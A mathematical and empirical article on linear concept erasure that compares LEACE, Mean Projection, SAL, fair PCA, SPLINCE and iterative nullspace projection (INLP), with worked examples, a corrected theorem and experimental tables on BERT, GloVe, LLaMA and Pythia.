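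−0.45/18 − 0.45/6 + 0.1 = −0.025 − 0.075 + 0.1 = 0,

and for the weight, where each term also carries its value of x,

−0.025(1) − 0.075(−1) + 0.1(−0.5) = 0.

These slopes weight the inputs at −1 three times as heavily as those at 1. The reweighted mean of class +1 is then (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, which equals the mean of class −1.

Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, worked out when this happens in general. Support vector machines minimise hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and they called a training problem degenerate if the best weights are all zero. They proved that a problem is degenerate if and only if the mean of the smaller class, which has *n* points, is a weighted average of the points in the larger class in which no point counts for more than 1/*n* of the total. Degeneracy doesn't depend on how heavily errors are penalised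 relative to large weights, so the condition also applies to hinge loss alone.

If the classes are equally large, the cap forces every point to keep its ordinary weight, so degeneracy again implies that the class means are equal. In the memo's first example, each class occupies two opposite corners of a unit square, so both means lie at its centre. The corner in the hinge loss also explains this result. With a 50/50 label, every constant score from −1 to 1 is optimal, including 0, where the loss is smooth for both classes. With unequal classes, the only optimal constant is at the loss's corner for the larger class.

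Rifkin and colleagues thought their condition was so strict that one should never expect it to hold in practice. That seems too optimistic for unbalanced labels with overlapping classes. Suppose the representation is a single number, normally distributed in the larger class. For a 90/10 label, the smaller class has one ninth the total weight of the larger, so the most extreme mean that reweighting the larger class can produce is the average of its top ninth. This is about 1.7 standard deviations from the centre, and hinge loss does not detect any difference in means up to that size. For a 70/30 label, the limit is about 0.9 standard deviations.

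Adding a single outlier can also make a support vector machine degenerate. Rifkin and colleagues proved that such a point exists for any training problem, and that it can lie anywhere in an unbounded region when the classes differ in size. By contrast, a point added to a given class makes the class means exactly equal at only one location. A linear classifier trained with hinge loss can therefore stop detecting a concept while the class means still differ. This matters for iterative projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes the direction a classifier has found.

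### A correction to the converse for two classes

The second theorem in the EleutherAI note on mean differences is a converse to the result that useful weights must satisfy β·δ > 0. It states that if β·δ > 0, then for every convex monotonic loss, some positive multiple of β with a suitable intercept is useful. This extends the converse described earlier for cross-entropy and would also cover hinge loss.

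The hinge example contradicts this. If class +1 is class 1, then δ = 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, and β = 1 gives β·δ = 0.5. The theorem then implies that some predictor cx + α with c > 0 has an expected hinge loss below 0.2, but the four cases rule that out.

The proof in the note sets the derivative of the expected loss to zero at the best constant predictor. Under hinge loss with unequal classes, that derivative may not exist. The theorem therefore needs to assume that a best constant score exists and that the loss is differentiable there. It also needs X to have enough finite moments to allow differentiation inside the expectation.

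The loss's slope g at the constant guess must also be non-zero. The proof arrives at the product of p, g and β·δ, but its last line keeps only β·δ. If g is zero, the product is zero whatever the means are. This happens at a constant score of 0 when the loss is max(0, −1 − s)² for class 1 and max(0, s − 1)² for class 0. This loss is convex, monotonic and smooth, but it penalises only scores that are wrong by more than 1. A constant score of 0 therefore has no loss on any input, so no predictor can do better, however far apart the means are.

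With these conditions added, the converse holds for cross-entropy, and for hinge loss when the two classes are equally common. The first theorem in the note does not need them because its proof does not use derivatives.

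## Zero covariance, and the projections that equalise the means in one step

For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss at the best constant guess is zero exactly when the class means are equal. This slope is the covariance between the representation and the class labels, with its sign reversed. An edit must therefore make that covariance zero for the representation to be linearly guarded, and this condition is useful because linear edits change covariances in a simple way.

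The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. To apply this to a class label, write Z as the list of its k class indicators Z_j. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has one row for each coordinate of X and one column for each class. The product X_i Z_j equals X_i inside class j and 0 outside it, so its average is P(Z = j) E[X_i | Z = j]. Therefore

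Cov(X_i, Z_j) = E[X_i Z_j] − E[X_i] E[Z_j] = P(Z = j) (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Every class has positive probability, so this covariance is zero exactly when coordinate i has the same mean in class j as in the whole population. The whole matrix is therefore zero if and only if all the class means are equal.

Column j also equals p_j(1 − p_j)δ_j, where p_j is the share of inputs in class j and δ_j is the mean of class j minus the mean of all other inputs. EleutherAI shows this in a note on erasure with known labels. With two classes, the columns are p(1 − p)δ and −p(1 − p)δ, so both are multiples of the mean difference δ.

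The columns always add up to zero, because the indicators add up to 1 for every input and a constant has no covariance with anything. In the earlier example with nouns, verbs and adjectives, the covariances are 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, which are the gradients with their signs reversed. Because the k columns add up to zero, the matrix has rank at most k − 1. The rank can be lower, and it is 1 if the means of three classes lie on a line.

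### Equal average scores in every class

Equal class means give every linear score the same average in every class, and the converse also holds. *LEACE* calls this property linear statistical parity and lists it as one more condition equivalent to linear guardedness. The covariances lead to the same result, because any linear score b + w·x satisfies

Cov(b + w·X, Z_j) = w·Cov(X, Z_j).

The identity above implies that a score has the same average in every class when these covariances are zero. They are zero for every w exactly when Σ_XZ is zero.

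The score can predict something other than the concept. If the BERT vectors guard gender, a linear score for "nurse" has the same average among women as among men. This rules out a perfect linear score for any occupation that is correlated with gender. Suppose 10% of the women and 2% of the men are nurses. A score of 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else would average 0.10 among women and 0.02 among men, so no linear function of the guarded vectors can produce it.

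Parity of average scores is weaker than demographic parity, a common fairness standard that requires a classifier's decisions to be independent of the attribute. In the original three-point dataset, the score x averages 0 in both classes, but a rule that accepts inputs with x > 1 accepts one third of class B and none of class A. Parity over all biographies also does not imply parity within one occupation.

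### When the label is a number

When Z is a number, such as age, the least-squares argument still shows that zero covariance is equivalent to guardedness under squared error, but not under convex losses in general.

The equivalence fails for absolute error. Exchanging the roles of X and Z in the three-point dataset gives a counterexample. The representation x is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The label is 0 whenever x = 0. When x = 1, it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. The label averages 0 in both cases, so its covariance with x is zero. The best constant guess under absolute error is the median, 0, with an expected error of 2/3. The predictor −x is right except when the label is 2, where it is wrong by 3, so its expected error is 1/2.

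Treating the three label values as three classes would reveal the difference in means, because x averages 0 when the label is 0 and 1 when the label is −1 or 2. A numerical label has one covariance for all its values, rather than one per class, so differences at low and high values can cancel. Zero covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the average representation is the same at every value of the label, but when it is, the proof by Jensen's inequality still works for every convex loss.

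### What an edit must do

An affine eraser replaces every representation x with Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix and b a constant vector. The constant has no effect on covariance, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edited representation therefore guards a class label if and only if P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. With two classes this means Pδ = 0.

Two inputs that differ by a multiple of δ then become identical, so no later step can recover the difference. For gender in BERT vectors, P needs to discard one of 768 dimensions. For part of speech with 18 tags, it needs to discard at most 17, and in an experiment on BERT, *LEACE* reduced the rank of the vectors by exactly 17.

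The condition determines what P must destroy but not what it does with everything else. Even P = 0 satisfies it, by giving every input the same vector. A more useful family of solutions for two classes is

P = I − δwᵀ / (wᵀδ),

where I is the identity matrix and w is any vector with wᵀδ ≠ 0. Substituting δ for x gives δ − δ = 0, as required. This edit subtracts from each x whatever multiple of δ brings the score w·x to zero. All the edited vectors therefore lie in the plane where w·x = 0. Every edit in the family moves points along δ, and w determines where they stop.

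The constant b affects the size of the edit but not guardedness. For any P, the mean squared change is smallest when b = E[X] − P E[X], which leaves the overall mean unchanged.

### Two edits of the same data

Suppose two equally common classes have means (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Then δ = (1, 0), and the overall mean is zero, so b = 0. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8.

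Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed the edit with w = δ, which they called Mean Projection:

P = I − δδᵀ / (δᵀδ).

Here it replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂). The first coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and the gap between the class means adds 0.25, so the mean squared change is 1.25.

LEACE uses w = (1, −0.8) for these data and replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.8x₂, x₂). This makes the class means equal, because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. The best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is 0.8x₂, which accounts for 0.64 of x₁'s variance of 1.25, so the mean squared change is only 0.61. Mean Projection moves the point (1.3, 1) to (0, 1), while LEACE moves it to (0.8, 1).

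| Edit | w | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (1, −0.8) | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.61 |
| Mean Projection | (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 1.25 |
| Another valid projection | (1, −2) | (2x₂, x₂) | 2.05 |
| Every input to the overall mean | none | (0, 0) | 2.25 |

All four edits equalise the class means, so no linear predictor can beat the constant guess after any of them. The edits differ only in how much else they change.

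For any w, the mean squared change is ‖δ‖² Var(w·X) / (w·δ)². It is smallest when w points along Σ_XX⁻¹δ, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X. Using the within-class covariance matrix instead gives the same direction, which here is (1, −0.8). The best w doesn't depend on how one measures length, because a different measure only changes the factor ‖δ‖². *LEACE* proves that, for any number of classes, if X has finite second moments, one eraser minimises the mean squared change for every measure of length that comes from an inner product.

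The general formula has the same logic. LEACE first subtracts the mean and whitens the data, which means transforming them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. It then finds the part of each whitened vector that lies in the directions that covary with Z, converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X]).

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ.

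Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of a given plane. But the condition Pδ = 0 doesn't specify the plane. LEACE also determines the plane, and its projection is usually oblique, which means it moves points along δ to a plane that isn't perpendicular to δ. The weights of a least-squares classifier on the same data also point along w. Iterative projection (INLP) goes wrong because it removes that direction instead of δ.

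If the label of every input is known, the edit can be smaller still. When the classes are equally common, EleutherAI's version for this case adds ½δ to every input in one class and subtracts ½δ from every input in the other. In the example, this reduces the change from LEACE's 0.61 to 0.25. The difference of 0.36 comes from LEACE having to apply the same rule to both classes. However, EleutherAI warns that because this edit depends on the label, it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear model to extract.

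### More than two classes

With k classes, Mean Projection needs k − 1 projections. For words labelled feminine, masculine or neutral, Haghighatkhah and colleagues used two directions, neutral minus feminine and neutral minus masculine. Projecting along the first direction changes the remaining mean difference, so one has to recompute it before the second projection. Projecting along the two original directions in turn equalises all three means only if the directions are perpendicular, or if they are parallel, in which case one projection is enough.

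Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, handle all classes at once with spectral attribute removal (SAL). A singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ gives perpendicular directions in X, ordered by how strongly they covary with the label, and SAL projects out the first r. If r equals the rank of Σ_XZ, these directions span its columns, and the projection makes the class means equal. *LEACE* calls this version full-rank SAL. For a two-class label coded as a single number, it is the same edit as Mean Projection.

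With a smaller r, some mean differences can remain. Shao and colleagues suggest taking the smallest r for which the largest singular value exceeds the largest one not removed by a chosen factor. This rule can choose an r below the rank of the covariance matrix, because the singular values left can be small without being zero.

Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions in an experiment on GloVe word vectors, although one should be enough for two classes. They took 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier predicted the gender association perfectly, and still did after they removed one direction. Removing a second lowered its accuracy to 50.2%. The first direction can hardly have been δ, because removing δ makes the class means equal, and a linear score that separates two classes perfectly has a different mean in each.

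A likely explanation is that the vectors were not centred. The derivation of SAL assumes that X has mean zero, which makes the average of XZᵀ the cross-covariance. If X is not centred and Z has an indicator for each class, the columns of that average point along the two class means. The strongest direction can then be close to the overall mean of the words, with the difference between the classes only the second strongest. Subtracting the overall mean first would avoid removing an extra dimension for it.

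Fair PCA also meets the condition, but it compresses the data at the same time. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto the subspace of a chosen dimension that keeps the most variance. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) adds the requirement that every linear function of the projected data be uncorrelated with a demographic attribute. Its algorithm first projects the data onto the subspace perpendicular to every column of Σ_XZ, then runs PCA within that subspace.

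With two groups, it can keep at most d − 1 dimensions. If it keeps all d − 1, it discards only δ, so in the original space it is the same as Mean Projection. To shorten the vectors further, a smaller target dimension can be used, but it then also discards directions unrelated to the attribute.

### How much of the equivalence was new

*LEACE* calls the link between linear guardedness and equal means a "previously unnoticed equivalence". Its appendix names fair PCA, Mean Projection and SAL as the closest earlier work, and says that these methods achieve linear guardedness although they "are unable to prove this fact".

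The fair PCA paper by Kleindessner and colleagues had already shown part of the chain of equivalences, that equal means, zero covariance and linear statistical parity are equivalent. Their ideal was a projection from which no classifier could predict the attribute. A linear projection can't always achieve this, so they considered only linear functions and required zero correlation instead of independence. They showed that this relaxed condition holds exactly when the projected groups have the same mean, and extended the result to several groups.

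They connected their condition to unpredictability only for two groups with Gaussian distributions and the same covariance matrix. In the limit of infinite data, equal means then make the two projected distributions identical, so no classifier can distinguish them. They did not show that, in general, a linear predictor can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues made the means equal on purpose, but only as a good heuristic, because the mean is one of the most characteristic values of a distribution. They measured guarding by how many errors the best linear classifier makes, and correctly warned that Mean Projection can perform poorly by that measure, because a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. The method they proved a guarantee for replaces the means with Tukey medians, which generalise the median to many dimensions. That method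 takes a lot of computation, so they recommended Mean Projection in practice.

The theorem for convex losses also had forerunners. The squared-error case follows from ordinary least-squares regression, and the condition that Rifkin and colleagues found for support vector machines in 1999 implies equal means when the two classes have the same size. But none of these works includes the result that equal means are necessary and sufficient when the opponent may choose any convex loss. The claim of novelty is fair for that result, but it is too broad if it also covers the equivalence between equal means and zero covariance.

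### Protecting a task as well

LEACE makes the smallest change on average, regardless of what the vectors are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition that protects a task label Y, such as occupation. Their method, SPLINCE, requires

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY,

and chooses the projection with the smallest mean squared change among those that satisfy both. The second condition applies to the whole covariance with the task. Preserving only its size would in general be a weaker requirement, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes.

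In the two-dimensional example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have covariances of 0.4 and 0.2 with the task label. Mean Projection changes these to 0 and 0.2, and LEACE changes them to 0.16 and 0.2. To keep both covariances unchanged, w must be perpendicular to (0.4, 0.2), which gives w = (1, −2), the third edit in the table. This edit replaces x₁ with 2x₂, whose covariance with the task label is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

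The mean squared change is then 2.05, more than three times that of LEACE. With only two coordinates, just one projection satisfies both conditions, so the change cannot be reduced, but in 768 dimensions many projections satisfy both. The conditions contradict each other only if some covariance with the task lies entirely in the directions that P must erase. With two classes and a single task covariance, this happens when Σ_XY is a non-zero multiple of δ, because P would have to both send δ to zero and leave it unchanged.

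Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperforms other erasers on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. But they prove that the choice between such projections makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without a penalty on its weights.

In the example, LEACE, Mean Projection and SPLINCE map (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), (0, x₂) and (2x₂, x₂), respectively. Each output contains only the information in x₂, so a new linear classifier can produce exactly the same scores from any of the three.

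The same holds for any two projections P and Q that send the same vectors to zero. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so P(x − Px) = 0. Q also sends x − Px to zero, so Qx = QPx. A linear function can therefore recover Qx from Px, and by the same argument Px from Qx.

The choice of edit matters if the classifier is trained with a penalty on the length of its weight vector. The shortest weight vector that produces the score x₂ has length 1 after Mean Projection, 0.78 after LEACE and 0.45 after SPLINCE, so the same score incurs a smaller penalty when the edit leaves x₂ on a larger scale. The choice also matters if the classifier is not retrained after the edit. A classifier that adds the two coordinates would give scores of x₂ after Mean Projection, 1.8x₂ after LEACE and 3x₂ after SPLINCE.

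### Erasing part of speech from language models

Editing the vectors inside a trained language model leaves the classifier fixed, since the later layers don't adapt to the edit. *LEACE* includes an experiment of this kind, which uses a procedure called concept scrubbing to remove linear information about part of speech from the input to every layer. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited vectors through the model to get the data for fitting the next eraser. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

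The experiment used LLaMA models from Meta and Pythia models from EleutherAI, with about 4.2 million tokens for fitting the erasers and another 4.2 million for evaluation. The table gives the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. The random edit is a control that removes a number of randomly chosen directions equal to the rank of the cross-covariance matrix. The last column shows a baseline that predicts each token using only its overall frequency.

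| Model | No edit | Random edit | LEACE | Full-rank SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
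| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

At the first layer, LEACE and full-rank SAL discard the same directions, so neither output gives a linear predictor any information about part of speech. But LLaMA 7B's loss rose by 1.04 bits per byte after LEACE and by 2.55 after SAL. Someone who ran only the SAL experiment would have concluded that the model depends much more on part of speech than the LEACE result suggests.

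This matters for amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a kind of linguistic information from a model and use the drop in performance to measure how much the model used it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the difficulty as removing the target information without changing the rest.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of oblique projection, because the version of SAL in the experiment also lacked the constant b. It therefore shifted the average vector at each layer, which LEACE does not do, and some of the extra damage may come from that shift. Giving SAL the same constant would separate the two effects.

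After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. LEACE made the smallest average change to the vectors that the condition allows at each layer, but a small average change can still have a large effect after many more layers process the result.

Oblique projections can lengthen individual vectors, which orthogonal projections never do. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE moves (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). In early scrubbing runs, the vectors at some layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. *LEACE* fixed this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix P and the orthogonal projection Q, αP + (1 − α)Q. This still guards the label, because if P and Q both send the columns of Σ_XZ to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

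## Iterative projection: why removing a classifier's direction is not enough

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a classifier to predict a concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeats on what is left. For a label with two classes, the theorem implies that removing one direction, the mean difference δ, is enough. INLP often takes dozens of rounds because a classifier's weights rarely point along δ.

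### The algorithm

INLP starts from a set of representations and their concept labels.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weights W have one row per class, or a single row w if there are only two classes.
2. Find the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors x with Wx = 0.
3. Project every representation orthogonally onto that nullspace. With two classes, this replaces x with Px, where P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw).
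4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it beats the majority guess, return to step 2 with its weights. Otherwise stop.

After step 3, the old classifier is useless because it gives every input the same scores. But Ravfogel and colleagues found that a new classifier could often still predict the label. Their explanation was that several directions can each capture part of a concept, and they concluded that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

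The final edit is the product of all the projections. For two classes and a convex loss, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones if gradient descent starts from zero weights. This holds because each training step adds a multiple of some input to the weights, and all the inputs already lie in the earlier nullspaces. The product is then an orthogonal projection. If the directions were not perpendicular, a later projection could reintroduce a component along a direction that was already removed, so their code directly computes the projection onto the intersection of all the nullspaces.

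### Removing w instead of δ

Each INLP step ensures that Pw = 0, but guardedness requires Pδ = 0. The projection sends only multiples of w to zero, so Pδ = 0 only when δ is a multiple of w. If the angle between them is θ, the remaining mean difference has length ‖δ‖ sin θ.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, δ = (1, 0) and a least-squares classifier has weights along w = (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from δ. The classifier uses x₂ even though x₂ has the same mean in both classes. Within each class x₂ is correlated with x₁, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in x₁.

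The first INLP step moves the class means from (±0.5, 0) to ±(0.195, 0.244), which are still 0.62 apart. This step leaves only one direction, so the second step deletes the rest of the space. The accuracies in the table assume that both classes are normally distributed.

| Edit | Length of mean difference | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 79.8% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 0.62 | 59.3% | 0.37 |
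| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Mean Projection | 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0 | 50% | 0.61 |

LEACE and the first INLP step both move the vectors onto the line w·x = 0. INLP moves each vector to the nearest point on the line, so (1.3, 1) goes to about (1.00, 1.24), while LEACE moves it to (0.8, 1). The INLP step leaves the class means unequal, because they become equal only if the vectors move along δ, as they do under LEACE.

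The first INLP step also makes x₂ depend on the class. The average of x₂ is 0 in both classes before the step, and 0.244 in one and −0.244 in the other after it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a projection can mix features in this way even under favourable conditions. They assumed that some coordinates hold only the concept and others only the main task, and that the concept's coordinates separate its classes perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier still puts weight on the task coordinates if they separate those classes among the points nearest the boundary. The first projection then mixes the two kinds of coordinates, and later projections can't undo this. In one of their illustrations, a profession classifier that did not depend on gender does so after a single INLP step.

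Part of this criticism applies to any eraser. If gender and profession are correlated, δ usually has a component along the profession coordinates, so removing δ changes them too. But INLP can mix the coordinates even when the profession coordinates have the same mean for women and men, as x₂ does in the example.

For least squares, w points along Σ_XX⁻¹δ, so it is parallel to δ only if δ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. After whitening, every direction is an eigenvector, so one round is enough. Whitening the data, running one round of INLP with least squares and reversing the whitening gives exactly LEACE.

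### What the number of rounds measures

Under cross-entropy or hinge loss, a classifier can beat the constant guess only if its weights β satisfy β·δ > 0, where δ is the mean difference. Each round that removes such a classifier's direction therefore shortens the mean difference, but the reduction may be small. If the weights were 80 degrees from the remaining mean difference in every round, 59% of the original length would still be left after 35 rounds.

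The means become equal once δ lies in the span of the removed directions. If that takes m rounds with a two-class label, INLP has removed m − 1 more dimensions than necessary.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that INLP is not optimal for linear regression. If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs and a vector y contains the labels, the best regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. INLP removes this direction first, but the only direction that needs removing is Xᵀy. If the data are centred and the label has two classes, Xᵀy is a multiple of δ.

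They also proved that INLP is optimal for another family of objectives, Rayleigh quotients, which have the form θᵀAθ/(θᵀθ) for a symmetric matrix A. One example is partial least squares, which finds the unit-length weights whose scores have the largest squared covariance with the label. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to θ·δ, so the best weights point along δ and INLP needs only one round. For a general A, successive rounds find its leading eigenvectors in order, and these are also the best directions to remove together.

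For classification they relied on experiments. They compressed the BERT vectors of the biographies to 300 dimensions, and a linear classifier trained on the result predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one INLP direction lowered this only to 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 rounds to lower gender accuracy to roughly the majority rate of 53.5%, and by then occupation accuracy had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%.

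The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* with a two-dimensional example. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of S, and let the representation be (S + aN, N). The difference between the class means always points along (1, 0), but the least-squares weights point along (1, −a). INLP takes one round if a = 0. For any other a, it takes two rounds and deletes the whole representation. Yet a changes only the coordinates, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers S.

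With a = 0.8, the weights again point along (1, −0.8). A linear predictor explains 64% of the label's variance before the first round and 12% after it. With a = 0.1, it explains only 0.6% after the first round, so a practical stopping rule might end the procedure there, even though some linear information about the label remains.

Jin and colleagues also simulated a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional space, removing one direction per round. The process took two rounds when they only rotated the coordinates, but eight rounds with each of the 200 transformations that stretched some directions more than others. When they used the covariance matrix to define which directions are perpendicular, it always took two rounds.

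### When INLP stops

Suppose INLP trains each classifier to the exact cross-entropy optimum and stops when the best weights are zero. The best weights are zero exactly when the class means are equal, so INLP stops as soon as the representation is linearly guarded, after at most d rounds.

If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy has no finite optimum, because larger weights always lower the loss. A small penalty on the squared weights fixes this without changing the stopping point.

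INLP can stop too early when its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). In the earlier hinge-loss example, where the labels are split 90/10, the best weights are zero even though the class means differ by 0.5, so INLP would find no direction to remove and would return the data unchanged.

This can happen even when all the classes are equally common, because people often handle several classes by training one SVM for each class against all the others. With 18 equally common part-of-speech tags, each SVM compares one tag with the other 17. If the representation is a single number, normally distributed among the other 17, an SVM trained with hinge loss can miss a difference of up to about 2 standard deviations between the one tag's mean and the mean of the rest.

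The usual stopping rule, which compares accuracy with the majority rate, gives no guarantee either. In the first section's example, with 10% of biographies about women, no classifier beats the majority guess although the means differ, so INLP would stop before removing anything. In the three-point dataset, the means are equal, but a linear classifier can label five sixths of the inputs correctly. If INLP used that classifier, it would delete the only coordinate, although the representation was already guarded.

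Some work still uses a classifier's accuracy to decide when to stop INLP. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses INLP to remove a fact that a language model needs halfway through a two-step reasoning problem, and stops when the classifier's accuracy falls below 10%, which took at most three rounds. If the fact has more than ten equally common values, 10% is still above the majority rate.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes a check on whether a linear difference between harmful and other prompts could explain a gap in scores between two stages of a model's training. The check runs INLP until the classifier does no better than guessing the majority class, and any gap that remains counts as evidence against that explanation. But the two kinds of prompt may still have different means at that point, and this difference could explain some of the remaining gap. Comparing the means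 directly would show whether they still differ.

### What the margin ignores

Haghighatkhah and colleagues criticised INLP on geometric grounds. When an SVM can separate two classes, its direction depends only on their convex hulls. A class's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. Points inside the hulls have no effect, however many there are. Two datasets with the same hulls therefore give the same direction, even if removing it hides the classes well in one dataset and badly in the other.

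For example, suppose class + consists of the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class − consists of (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). If all four points are equally common, the difference between the class means is δ = (2, 0), so one INLP step equalises the means.

Now suppose that 90% of class + is at (1, 1) and 90% of class − is at (−1, −1). The hulls and the SVM's direction stay the same, but δ becomes (2, 1.6). Removing (1, 0) leaves x₂, whose class means are 0.8 and −0.8. A linear predictor that uses x₂ can reach an expected cross-entropy of 0.325, far below the 0.693 of a constant guess.

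Removing δ instead makes 0.693 the lowest attainable value. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted misclassified points, and by that measure removing δ does no better here than the INLP step, because a threshold on the remaining coordinate still classifies 90% of the inputs correctly. The other 10% of each class lie far enough on the wrong side to make the class means equal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledged that Mean Projection has this weakness to outliers.

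### One projection against many

Like the SAL experiment, the first INLP experiments used GloVe vectors for gendered words, and they also used vectors for neutral words. Over 35 rounds, a linear SVM's accuracy in distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mean Projection. For the two gendered classes, one projection lowered the accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With the neutral words included, two projections lowered the accuracy to about 34%, close to the one third expected from guessing, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 35%.

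They also compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after each edit. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours and Mean Projection changed 8.

The extra rounds of INLP seemed to help on one test, SimLex-999, which measures how well distances between word vectors match human judgements of similarity. After 35 rounds the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection hardly changed it. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that the vectors contain a large gender component unrelated to those judgements.

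To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied Mean Projection once and then removed 34 random directions, repeating this 500 times. The average correlation was 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 fell within the 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50. Removing 35 random directions without Mean Projection gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared 300 rounds of INLP on BERT vectors of the biographies with Mean Projection, which used one mean direction for each of the 28 occupations. Occupation accuracy was similar, at 74.7% for INLP and 75.2% for Mean Projection, but INLP reduced the gender gap in correct predictions further, to 0.065 compared with 0.083.

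More recent measurements also show how slowly INLP can work on a two-class label. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports using it on five language models to erase the direction that indicates whether a statement is correct. AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one, started between 0.77 and 0.94 and was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

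INLP removes more dimensions when the label has many classes, because each round can remove one direction per class. In the BERT experiment in *LEACE*, LEACE erased part of speech by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier still predicted part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common class.

The choice of method also changed where part-of-speech information appeared to be in the network. The experiment edited one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT's word predictions became. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, we can't tell how much of its effect at layer 6 comes from losing part-of-speech information.

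Removing random directions as a control helps separate the two causes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased three grammatical labels from BERT and, for each method, also removed an equal number of random directions. If BERT relies on the label, erasing it should do more harm than removing random directions. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was 94.1 without any edit.

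| | Grammatical relation (41 classes) | Fine part of speech (45 classes) | Coarse part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| After as many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Directions removed by Mean Projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after Mean Projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
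| After as many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Accuracy after LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| After as many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

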